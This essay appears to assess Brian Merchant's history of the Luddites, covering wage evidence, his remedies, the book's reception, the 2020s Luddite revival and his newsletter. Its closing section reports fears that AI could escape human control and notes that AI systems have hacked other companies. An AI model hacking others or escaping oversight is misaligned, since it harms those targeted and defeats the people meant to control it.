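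Merchant explained the phrase "tech titan" to Rushkoff in *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?* His model is Richard Arkwright, who patented a water-powered spinning machine. Merchant says that Arkwright took the idea from others, and that his real innovation, like Bezos's, was his willingness to impose punishing conditions. Historians can test this claim about how Arkwright got rich. But Arkwright died in 1792, and his machine spun yarn, which was not what the Luddites were fighting about. Many of the men they did fight were small masters such as Samuel Swallow, whose workshop was at his house, so "tech titan" describes him poorly.

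The New Republic's larger objection is that the Luddites lived when capitalism was "only just forcing itself into the world", and they still had old customs and close communities to defend. Workers today have grown up with wages and bosses, and the reviewer sees "no golden age within living memory" to inspire them. After 1813, resistance took other forms, such as trade unions and Chartism, the mass campaign of the 1830s and 1840s for working men's right to vote.

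Merchant answers the point about the golden age. He writes that Americans now romanticise the steady job with benefits and a pension as people in the early 1800s romanticised the weaver's cottage, and he told Bateman about car workers who could afford houses sixty or seventy years ago, which is within living memory. He has less to say about Chartism and the unions. If workers responded to the factory by winning the vote and the right to bargain, the conflict has recurred on different terms, and an Amazon worker may have more to learn from those later movements than from the croppers.

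### Who gained from the first machines

Educated people in the Luddites' day generally believed that machines would benefit everyone in the end. Project Syndicate (2014) quotes the radical Thomas Paine, who thought every labour-saving machine was a blessing to the human family, and reports that the economist David Ricardo at first agreed. On this view, machines would put some people out of work for a time, but the greater wealth would eventually bring full employment at higher wages.

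Ricardo later changed his mind, and wage data suggest his revised view was right. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 per cent. Most of the difference went to profits, and wages began to keep pace with output only around the middle of the nineteenth century. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, add that cotton weavers' real wages failed to rise for decades, although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. They argue that automation raises wages when it also creates new tasks for people or increases hiring elsewhere, and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

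These findings also bear on Bateman's question about consumers, because real wages are adjusted for prices and so already include the benefit of cheaper cloth. Even with that benefit, the average worker was only slightly better off after sixty years, according to Allen's figures.

Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983) were much more optimistic in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution*, estimating that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Economic historians still argue about the price indexes behind such estimates. But even if their estimate is right, the big rise began years after the Luddites' defeat, and an average that includes engineers and clerks can hide the losses of ruined croppers. The evidence supports Merchant's account of who suffered during the Luddites' lifetimes, but not if he means that workers never gained. War, bad harvests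 and a growing population also held wages down.

### What the uprising achieved

In *Learning From the Luddites*, published in the Washington Free Beacon, Robert Bellafiore, who works at a think tank that promotes innovation, doubts that anyone should copy a movement that "lost handily". But he agrees with Merchant that the state, rather than the machines themselves, decided the outcome. He leaves open whether Parliament backed the right side.

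Merchant denies that the Luddites' defeat was total, since many owners gave in to their threats. Knox quotes his claim that the Lancashire Luddites "delayed the mass adoption of power looms for several years", and a review on Portside credits them with buying time for political reform. The concessions are well attested, but the delay is harder to judge because trade was bad and the power loom was only just becoming profitable, so mill owners had reasons to wait even without the burning of the Westhoughton mill.

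He also credits the Luddites with helping to end the ban on unions. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, and Merchant told Bateman that some former Luddites worked for the repeal. Karpf calls the repeal one of the first important steps towards the modern labour movement. Fifth Estate's *Who Killed Ned Ludd?* gives the opposite account. It argues that the authorities hardly enforced the ban, that courts often treated unions as legal, and that some members of Parliament, hoping unions would absorb the Luddites' energy, blamed employers for not making more use of them. Unions would then have been a tame alternative to Luddism. Both accounts could be partly true, since a government frightened by machine-breaking has a good reason to tolerate unions. But the repeal came eleven years after the hangings at York, and the order of events alone does not show that Luddism led to it.

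### Merchant's remedies

The first of Merchant's three main remedies comes from the Luddites' own time. Some cloth workers proposed taxing the extra cloth that a machine produced and using the proceeds to support workers. Merchant compares this to the robot tax that the politician Andrew Yang might propose. The tax would suit Bateman's consumers fairly well, because they could keep most of the savings while the people who lost their trade got some compensation. But an official could measure yards of cloth, and it is much less obvious how to measure the extra output of a law firm that uses AI.

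In the short term, Merchant puts his hopes in union contracts. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023, and the PEN Guild, a union of journalists at *Politico*, has a contract that requires management to give notice before introducing AI that would seriously affect their work. Merchant says management has already violated the clause and the union has had to fight over it, but he still thinks having the clause is better than not having it. Few American workers belong to a union, though, and the freelancers in "AI Killed My Job" are the easiest for companies to do without.

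Merchant's most ambitious remedy is worker control. He imagines that the cloth trades could have brought the new machines into worker-run workshops, though he grants that they might have produced less. He recommends Cherry's *The Future Encyclopedia of Luddism*, an alternative history in which the Luddites won, for a picture of such a world. Merchant admits that existing driver-owned apps struggle against a competitor with billions in venture capital. Driverless cars may soon be a worse problem for them. Overland notes that Uber has long said drivers are not "core" to its business and is experimenting with driverless cars. Drivers who own only the app would then have little bargaining power, and would need to own the cars as well.

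In *The Attenuated Politics of Popular Luddism*, a review for the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, Allison (2024) asks whether the lessons Merchant draws are even possible within capitalism. Allison is a friendly critic who praises Merchant's "exceptional moral clarity" in the review's opening, which Zaccone (2024) posted to a mailing list in *on the Luddites and their current relevance*. Of the three remedies, the doubt applies most to worker control. Union contracts on AI already exist, and governments already tax companies, but co-operatives would have to raise enormous sums from investors who expect control in return, or else persuade a government to provide the money.

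## The book's reception and its part in the Luddite revival

Reviewers with very different politics praised the book's historical account, but they disagreed about its comparison with Big Tech and whether a defeated movement is worth imitating.

### The verdicts

Kyle Chayka, in the *New Yorker*, called the book a gripping narrative but found its analytical sections weaker. In *New Scientist*, Hsu (2023) welcomed a "myth-busting" account of the Luddites, whose name has been an insult for two centuries. Mueller, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times*, thought Merchant capably set the uprising in its historical context. Mueller was hardly neutral, since he counts himself among "today's Luddish writers" and had published his own book on the subject two years earlier. He also observes that writers keep reshaping the Luddites to suit the present. E. P. Thompson brought them into 1960s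 debates about political consciousness, and Kirkpatrick Sale used them for environmental politics in the 1990s.

Some critics were less enthusiastic. Book Marks, a website that collects extracts from reviews, quotes one who thought Merchant made it easy to see the factory owners as "mustache-twirling villains" and another who found his chatty style distracting.

Hachette, the book's British publisher, advertises it as longlisted for the *Financial Times* Business Book of the Year. It did not make the six-title shortlist, which included Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk (Books+Publishing, *FT Business Book of the Year Award shortlist*, 2023). When Yatchisin wrote his review, he compared the two books' Amazon rankings and found Isaacson's at number 47 and Merchant's at 17,280. Those rankings change constantly, so one figure is a poor measure of total sales, but Merchant's book was clearly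 not a major seller at that point.

Karpf, who writes about the technology forecasts of the 1990s, gave the warmest verdict among critics of the technology industry, calling the book "phenomenal" and saying he expected to name it his book of the year. He gives much of the credit to its timing. Sale had attempted something similar in 1995, when the biggest effects of Big Tech were Windows 95, AOL and the Netscape browser, and readers had less reason to feel threatened. Karpf also thinks Sale was a poor advocate because he insisted that humanity was doomed unless it learned to live simply.

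Karpf adds that specialists would find Merchant's history uncontroversial. That judgment is right about the book's central correction, but too generous to its account of Mellor's thoughts and conversations and to its claims about how much machinery contributed to the workers' hardship.

Jennifer Delton, a historian of the United States at Skidmore College, also praises the history, calling it "superb" in *What Now, Humanist?*. But she writes in her summary that "weavers and hosiers" smashed the machines, when the hosiers were the knitters' opponents. Karpf names the power loom as the technology the Luddites opposed. Such slips suggest that the reviewers' praise is better evidence that the book is readable and its main argument persuasive than that its details are right.

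Bellafiore, writing in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, accepted the correction but found the storytelling breathless, with too many one-sentence paragraphs. He thought Merchant followed individuals so closely that he neglected the wider movement, then jumped to sweeping claims about capitalism.

Knox, reviewing the book for the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate*, took the opposite view from Chayka. He found the writing urgent only when Merchant reaches the present, and thought the chapters on Byron and Mary Shelley looked like a search for a stronger hook. He also called the link between the two periods "more analogous than causal". This is a fair criticism, because the subtitle promises the "origins" of a rebellion, and Amazon's warehouse workers could want a union without having heard of the croppers. Allison, writing from the socialist left, doubted that the lessons Merchant draws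 can be applied under capitalism.

Delton is the most pessimistic. She thinks everything in the book suggests that the Luddites' defeat was inevitable, whereas Bellafiore drew the opposite lesson. She considers unions a poor answer because they are weaker in the United States than at any time since Congress guaranteed their rights in 1935, and because people resent them for blocking innovation. She also complains that Merchant never asks readers to stop AI, and calls his position "just a more leftist version of the we-have-to-adapt argument".

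### Whether the book started the revival

In the 2020s, critics of technology companies and AI began to call themselves Luddites again. The claim that Merchant's book sparked this revival could mean three things, each with different evidence: that the revival began after the book, that it grew because of the book, or that people took their history and vocabulary from it.

The revival predates Merchant's book. Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work*, subtitled *The Luddites Were Right about Why You Hate Your Job*, came out in 2021. Loeb opened his review of it, *Specters of Ludd*, by announcing that the specter of Luddism was haunting technological society. In June 2021 the American left-wing magazine *Current Affairs* published its own defence of the Luddites, *The Luddites Were Right*, which begins with delivery workers at three hospitals who in 2013 attacked robots with baseball bats and shut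 some of them away in basements.

The social scientist Jathan Sadowski (2021) called himself a Luddite in *I'm A Luddite. You Should Be One Too*. He described this as "a proud proclamation" and predicted that readers who learned what Luddism stood for would sympathise. The reprint in Monash Lens, his university's magazine, takes its example of "Luddite" as an insult from a report in which the consultancy Accenture urged hospitals to embrace AI. By then, Sadowski was also presenting *This Machine Kills*, a podcast on technology and capitalism, with the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr.

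Writers on the left had already made the main correction in Merchant's book before it came out. An essay in the magazine Logic called for "decelerationist" politics, arguing that technology left to run its course would strengthen reactionary billionaires. It distinguished these politics from the "slow lifestyle" popular with the better-off, which it rejected.

A group of New York teenagers gave up their smartphones and called themselves the Luddite Club, and *The New York Times* made them famous in December 2022. Quartz's article on Merchant's book quotes a member, Lola Shub, who said that after she got a flip phone "I started using my brain". The teenagers didn't use the word "Luddite" in Merchant's sense, since they were worried about attention and had little to say about wages.

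The Hollywood writers' strike began in May 2023 and ended the day after the book's American edition came out. The strike was only loosely part of the Luddite revival, because writers could strike over AI without calling themselves Luddites.

Merchant remarks on page 388 that more critics were already endorsing the Luddites, and the novelist Patrick McGinty notes in the Cleveland Review of Books that the book records people adding "Luddite" to their social media profiles. Bushwick interviewed Merchant at the time of publication for the *Scientific American* piece *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, and said she had been hearing about the movement a lot, particularly in connection with generative AI. The revival was still small, and one critic on Book Marks wrote that Merchant "hunts optimistically" for signs of a Luddite comeback "and keeps being disappointed".

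### What later writers took from it

Some readers say the book changed their minds. McGinty had spent years learning about sensors and reading transit studies to argue against driverless cars. Merchant gave him a simpler argument, that he does not trust many of the people who run the companies. An essay on the Rochester Institute of Technology's website describes a similar change. Its author used to open critical talks about technology by telling the audience, "I'm not a Luddite", but after reading Merchant wondered whether the label fitted after all.

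Other writers took up Merchant's history of the Luddites. *The Neo-Luddite Movement*, posted on Jason Kottke's blog in March 2024, draws on the audiobook and on an essay Merchant wrote for *The Atlantic*, although Sale's generation had already used the name "neo-Luddite". Delton's review grew out of a faculty reading group that called its programme "Luddite summer". In October 2025, *We should all be Luddites*, from the mainstream Washington think tank Brookings, cited Merchant and proposed a "Luddite ethic" for the present.

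Brookings addresses journalists, academics, policymakers and educators. It advises reporters to call an AI system's mistake an "error" instead of a "hallucination", and it wants lawmakers to regulate where employers may use AI as well as how companies develop it. These proposals are sensible, but they change the Luddite idea considerably. Merchant's true Luddites organise with the people a technology harms, whereas Brookings mostly asks professionals to do their own jobs more critically. Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft are among its donors, which suggests how respectable the word "Luddite" had become.

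In a July 2026 Salon essay, Andi Zeisler credited Merchant with correcting the record on the Luddites. The essay is about winning back attention from technology companies, a subject closer to the Luddite Club's concerns than to Merchant's. It begins with a speech that Senator Chris Murphy gave at Wesleyan University in May 2026. Murphy urged the graduates to resist efficiency and criticised an economy that rewards companies for profit whatever they do to workers. He then promised that he was not a Luddite. He agreed with much of Merchant's book, but nearly three years after its publication he still thought that being called a Luddite would hurt him.

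Other works closely resemble Merchant's, but the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced them. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) studies queer artists who refuse to use generative AI or who remove their work from searchable platforms. It compares them to the Luddites, whom it describes as workers who saw "that the future on offer was not meant for them". That description fits Merchant's views, but it also fits the views Mueller and Sadowski held in 2021. Sadowski's later book, *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), is also weak evidence of influence, because it develops a position he held before Merchant's book came out.

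John Cassidy's essay in *The New Yorker* of 21 April 2025, printed as *Luddite Lessons* and also titled *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution*, is another doubtful case. It opens with the attack on Rawfolds mill and describes the croppers' craft at length, much as Merchant does. But Rawfolds has been central to Luddite histories since Peel, so anyone writing about Yorkshire would probably start there. Cassidy also quotes a letter sent after Horsfall's murder that hailed "the avenging of the death of the two brave youths" killed at Rawfolds. Because the letter dates from the time, it supports Merchant's revenge story better than anything in Peel does, though it shows how some Luddites understood the murder and not what Mellor himself felt.

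The book had the least influence on the largest recent movement against technology companies, which can be explained without it. Hsu's review, which Portside reprinted as *Taking a Hammer to It*, ends by observing that nobody was smashing up data centres "just yet". By the summer of 2026 Americans were suing to stop data centres, packing planning meetings about them and vandalising the AI-assisted surveillance cameras of a company called Flock. Selinger and Ramjee (2026), in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, explain the change by "salience". Data centres have existed for decades, and privacy scholars had long warned about cameras that read number plates, but people tolerated both until they became so visible.

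Writers can link the Luddites to the data-centre protests without drawing on Merchant. Open Culture's *Rage Against the Machines* (2026) makes this link through a University of Cambridge article and a YouTube history video. It also mentions Luddite clubs on college campuses and a "Summer of Ludd" without social media at the New School in New York.

Merchant has reported on this opposition from the start. In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, Merchant (2026) cites a survey in which 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre where they live. He also describes a grand jury that refused to indict a man caught on camera destroying Flock equipment. A book with modest early sales cannot have caused opposition on that scale. Chayka wrote in 2023 that attacking server farms would be useless because companies could run the software elsewhere. That objection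 may not apply to the current protests, because opponents now mostly try to stop data centres before they are built, and companies will struggle to find other sites if three-quarters of the country objects.

The book probably helped the revival grow among people who write about technology, several of whom say it did. Its effect cannot be separated from that of generative AI, which gave millions of office workers their own reason to wonder about the croppers. Merchant's clearest contribution is a detailed, readable history that other writers could cite when reclaiming the word "Luddite".

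### The newsletter and the warnings of extinction

Merchant now makes the argument mainly in a newsletter, also called *Blood in the Machine*. In October 2026 its home page listed more than 45,000 subscribers and described it as written "for everyone Silicon Valley is happening to". Subscribers get at least one article a week and a podcast on Fridays. Besides the testimonies in *AI Killed My Job*, he covers surveillance, union campaigns and the protests against data centres. He keeps most of it free and relies on readers who choose to pay.

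In September 2026 Merchant had to deal with the fear that AI could kill everyone, which the book's history does not cover. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that almost everyone there and at OpenAI thought their systems had a decent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Safety researchers still at both companies agreed that they were worried, and two more AI employees quit.

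Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, told readers not to worry about AI going rogue. He attributed the harm AI systems have done, from hacking other companies to generating lists of people to kill, to the people who "programmed, calibrated, and directed them". He regards much of the talk of extinction as "doom marketing" that impresses investors and governments with the product's power. He thinks Coxon's warning spread because the public already distrusted the companies, and that it may help the movement against them even though he considers the fear mistaken.

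The charge that the fear is marketing fits a chief executive raising money better than it fits an employee who quits his job. Coxon denied that the fear was a stunt and said that executives admit it in private but tone it down for the press. A company could also profit from a warning that is true.

More seriously, Merchant's reply assumes the point in dispute. He extends the book's premise about who is responsible for layoffs to extinction, answering that people direct the systems, but the researchers fear that people will lose control of them. Not all of his examples show people directing the systems, either. He writes that companies "allowed" their systems to hack other firms, which is different from ordering it. Delton had already asked what follows if the problem is the technology, "as its inventors seem to believe", and why a union or a democratic collective would control it any better.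 Her question is a more alarming version of Loeb's objection about computing under new owners.

The day after his article, Merchant published a conversation with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, whose book *End Times Fascism* had just appeared. They discussed how wealthy technologists gain power from apocalyptic visions and exploit real crises to sell their products. In *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) sets aside extinction and asks why companies that believe there is even a small chance of it are still building AI. Continuing to build would be reckless if a company believes its own warning, and the warning would be dishonest if it doesn't, so his question matters whether or not the fear is justified.

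Competition among the first factory owners suggests another answer. Delton notes that many of them wanted to honour their old obligations to their workers but could not afford to. An AI company that fears the technology but expects a rival to build it anyway faces much the same pressure, and would still face it under new owners.
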